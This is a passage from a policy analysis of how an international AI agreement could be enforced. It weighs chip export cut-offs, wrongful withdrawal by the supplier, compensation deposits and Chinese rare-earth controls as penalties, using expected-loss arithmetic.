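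China has its own reasons to avoid retaliating with rare earths. Global Rift points out that export controls encourage buyers to find other suppliers, and that Chinese exporters benefit from the truce. The United States has funded mines, recycling and stockpiles, and companies in Australia are expanding. Bloomberg Intelligence expects output of the two main magnet metals outside China to grow about 4.4-fold between 2024 and 2030, but still fall 36% short. China will therefore still be able to retaliate with rare earths for most of the period when chip controls are strongest.

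A supplier could stockpile enough rare earths and magnets to last the first year of a cut-off. The agreement could also treat retaliation against a properly established finding as a further breach that extends the penalty. That rule would have little effect on a government that had already decided to leave, but it might discourage retaliation by one that hoped to regain access.

### Withdrawal without a breach

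A recipient may comply fully and still lose access to chips because the supplier wants a trade concession or a new administration dislikes the deal. That risk makes the offer less attractive and weakens deterrence, since a recipient that could lose access even if it complies has less to lose by cheating.

The earlier condition needs a small change to account for the risk of wrongful withdrawal. The threat of a cut-off deters a breach only to the extent that the breach makes a cut-off more likely. In the worked case, a recipient with 100,000 chips would lose $7.5 billion in a cut-off. If the chance of a cut-off is 48% after a breach and zero otherwise, the expected loss is $3.6 billion, which exceeds the $3 billion gain from the breach. If a recipient that complies still faces a 10% chance of wrongful withdrawal, a breach raises the chance of a cut-off by only 38 percentage points. The extra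 expected loss is then $2.85 billion, which is less than the gain, so the threat no longer deters the breach.

American conduct makes this a realistic concern. The United States has used the H20 chip and the Affiliates Rule as leverage in negotiations, and its November rule cut access to rented compute during a truce. There was no AI agreement for China to break, and the United States had not promised to keep that access open, but a recipient could still conclude that the supplier will change the terms when it suits its interests.

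An agreement could limit the supplier's power to act alone, as the illustrative clause does by having an inspectorate decide whether a breach has occurred. Aarne and Petrie propose similar protections for flexHEG agreements. States would use the system only against genuine threats to international security, and could write safeguards against abuse into their national laws or even their constitutions. If the governments responsible for the chips' rules could not agree on an update, a majority of them could extend the existing rules. A chip agreement could likewise let a majority of members keep deliveries going during a dispute. But these protections depend on the supplier obeying the agreement, because no inspectorate can force an American company to ship chips that the US government has forbidden it to export.

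Compensation would help even if the supplier ignored the procedure. Suppose the supplier deposited $3 billion, which the recipient would receive if deliveries stopped without a finding of breach. In the worked case, this would reduce the recipient's loss from a wrongful withdrawal from $7.5 billion to $4.5 billion. With a 10% chance of wrongful withdrawal, its expected loss while complying would be $450 million. Cheating would then cost it $3.15 billion more than complying, which would again be enough to deter the breach. The deposit would have to be held where the supplier could not freeze it, and someone other than the supplier would have to decide whether the recipient had breached. Otherwise the supplier could keep the money by freezing the deposit or falsely accusing the recipient.

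A deposit cannot fully compensate a government that has built hospital or military systems around the chips, so some recipients would still want to own enough chips for their essential services.

### Penalties for an American breach

A chip clause puts pressure on countries that buy chips, but the United States designs most of the advanced ones and controls their export. If an American company exceeded the training limit with Washington's approval, China could not respond by withholding Nvidia's chips. A small importer might accept this inequality in return for access, but China would have much less reason to accept limits that only the United States could enforce.

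Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in theory apply a chip clause to the United States, because American chip designers depend on Taiwanese factories, South Korean memory and Dutch chipmaking machines. But all three countries rely on the United States for their security, and their chip companies rely on American customers or technology, so few governments would believe a promise by any of them to cut off supplies to the United States.

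China could instead stop observing the limits itself, which is the penalty in both formal models. It could do this quickly and without anyone else's consent, but the threat works only if the United States fears a Chinese programme more than it values what it would gain from a breach. Carrying out the threat would also restart the race the agreement was meant to prevent. Cooperation is harder to sustain when the two sides have unequal prospects in a race. In Gan's base example, if the leader expects 60% of the control instead of half, cooperation can be sustained only through month 2.9, because the follower gains less from the agreement and has more reason to cheat.

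Hardware licences that both governments had to sign, giving each a veto, would be the most even-handed penalty, but they do not exist yet and Washington is unlikely to accept them. Aarne and Petrie also consider a narrower veto that would block only new kinds of training run. They do not expect governments to use either veto regularly. The vetoes would be meant to give a lagging state enough leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

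Rare earth export controls are China's most practical option for penalizing an American breach of an early agreement. China could publish its October 2025 controls as the penalty and keep them suspended while the United States complied. The same inspectorate would judge both countries under the same deadlines. China already has the rules and the market power, and American industry has experienced how quickly shortages can begin.

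Unlike the chip penalty China faced, the rare-earth penalty would hurt carmakers and defence companies more directly than AI developers, so Washington might protect an AI programme and accept the harm to other industries. The penalty would also weaken as new mines and refineries opened, just as the chip penalty would weaken as Chinese chips improved. To avoid punishing countries that had kept to the agreement, China would need to exempt their factories and stop claiming control over foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths, except those bound for the United States.
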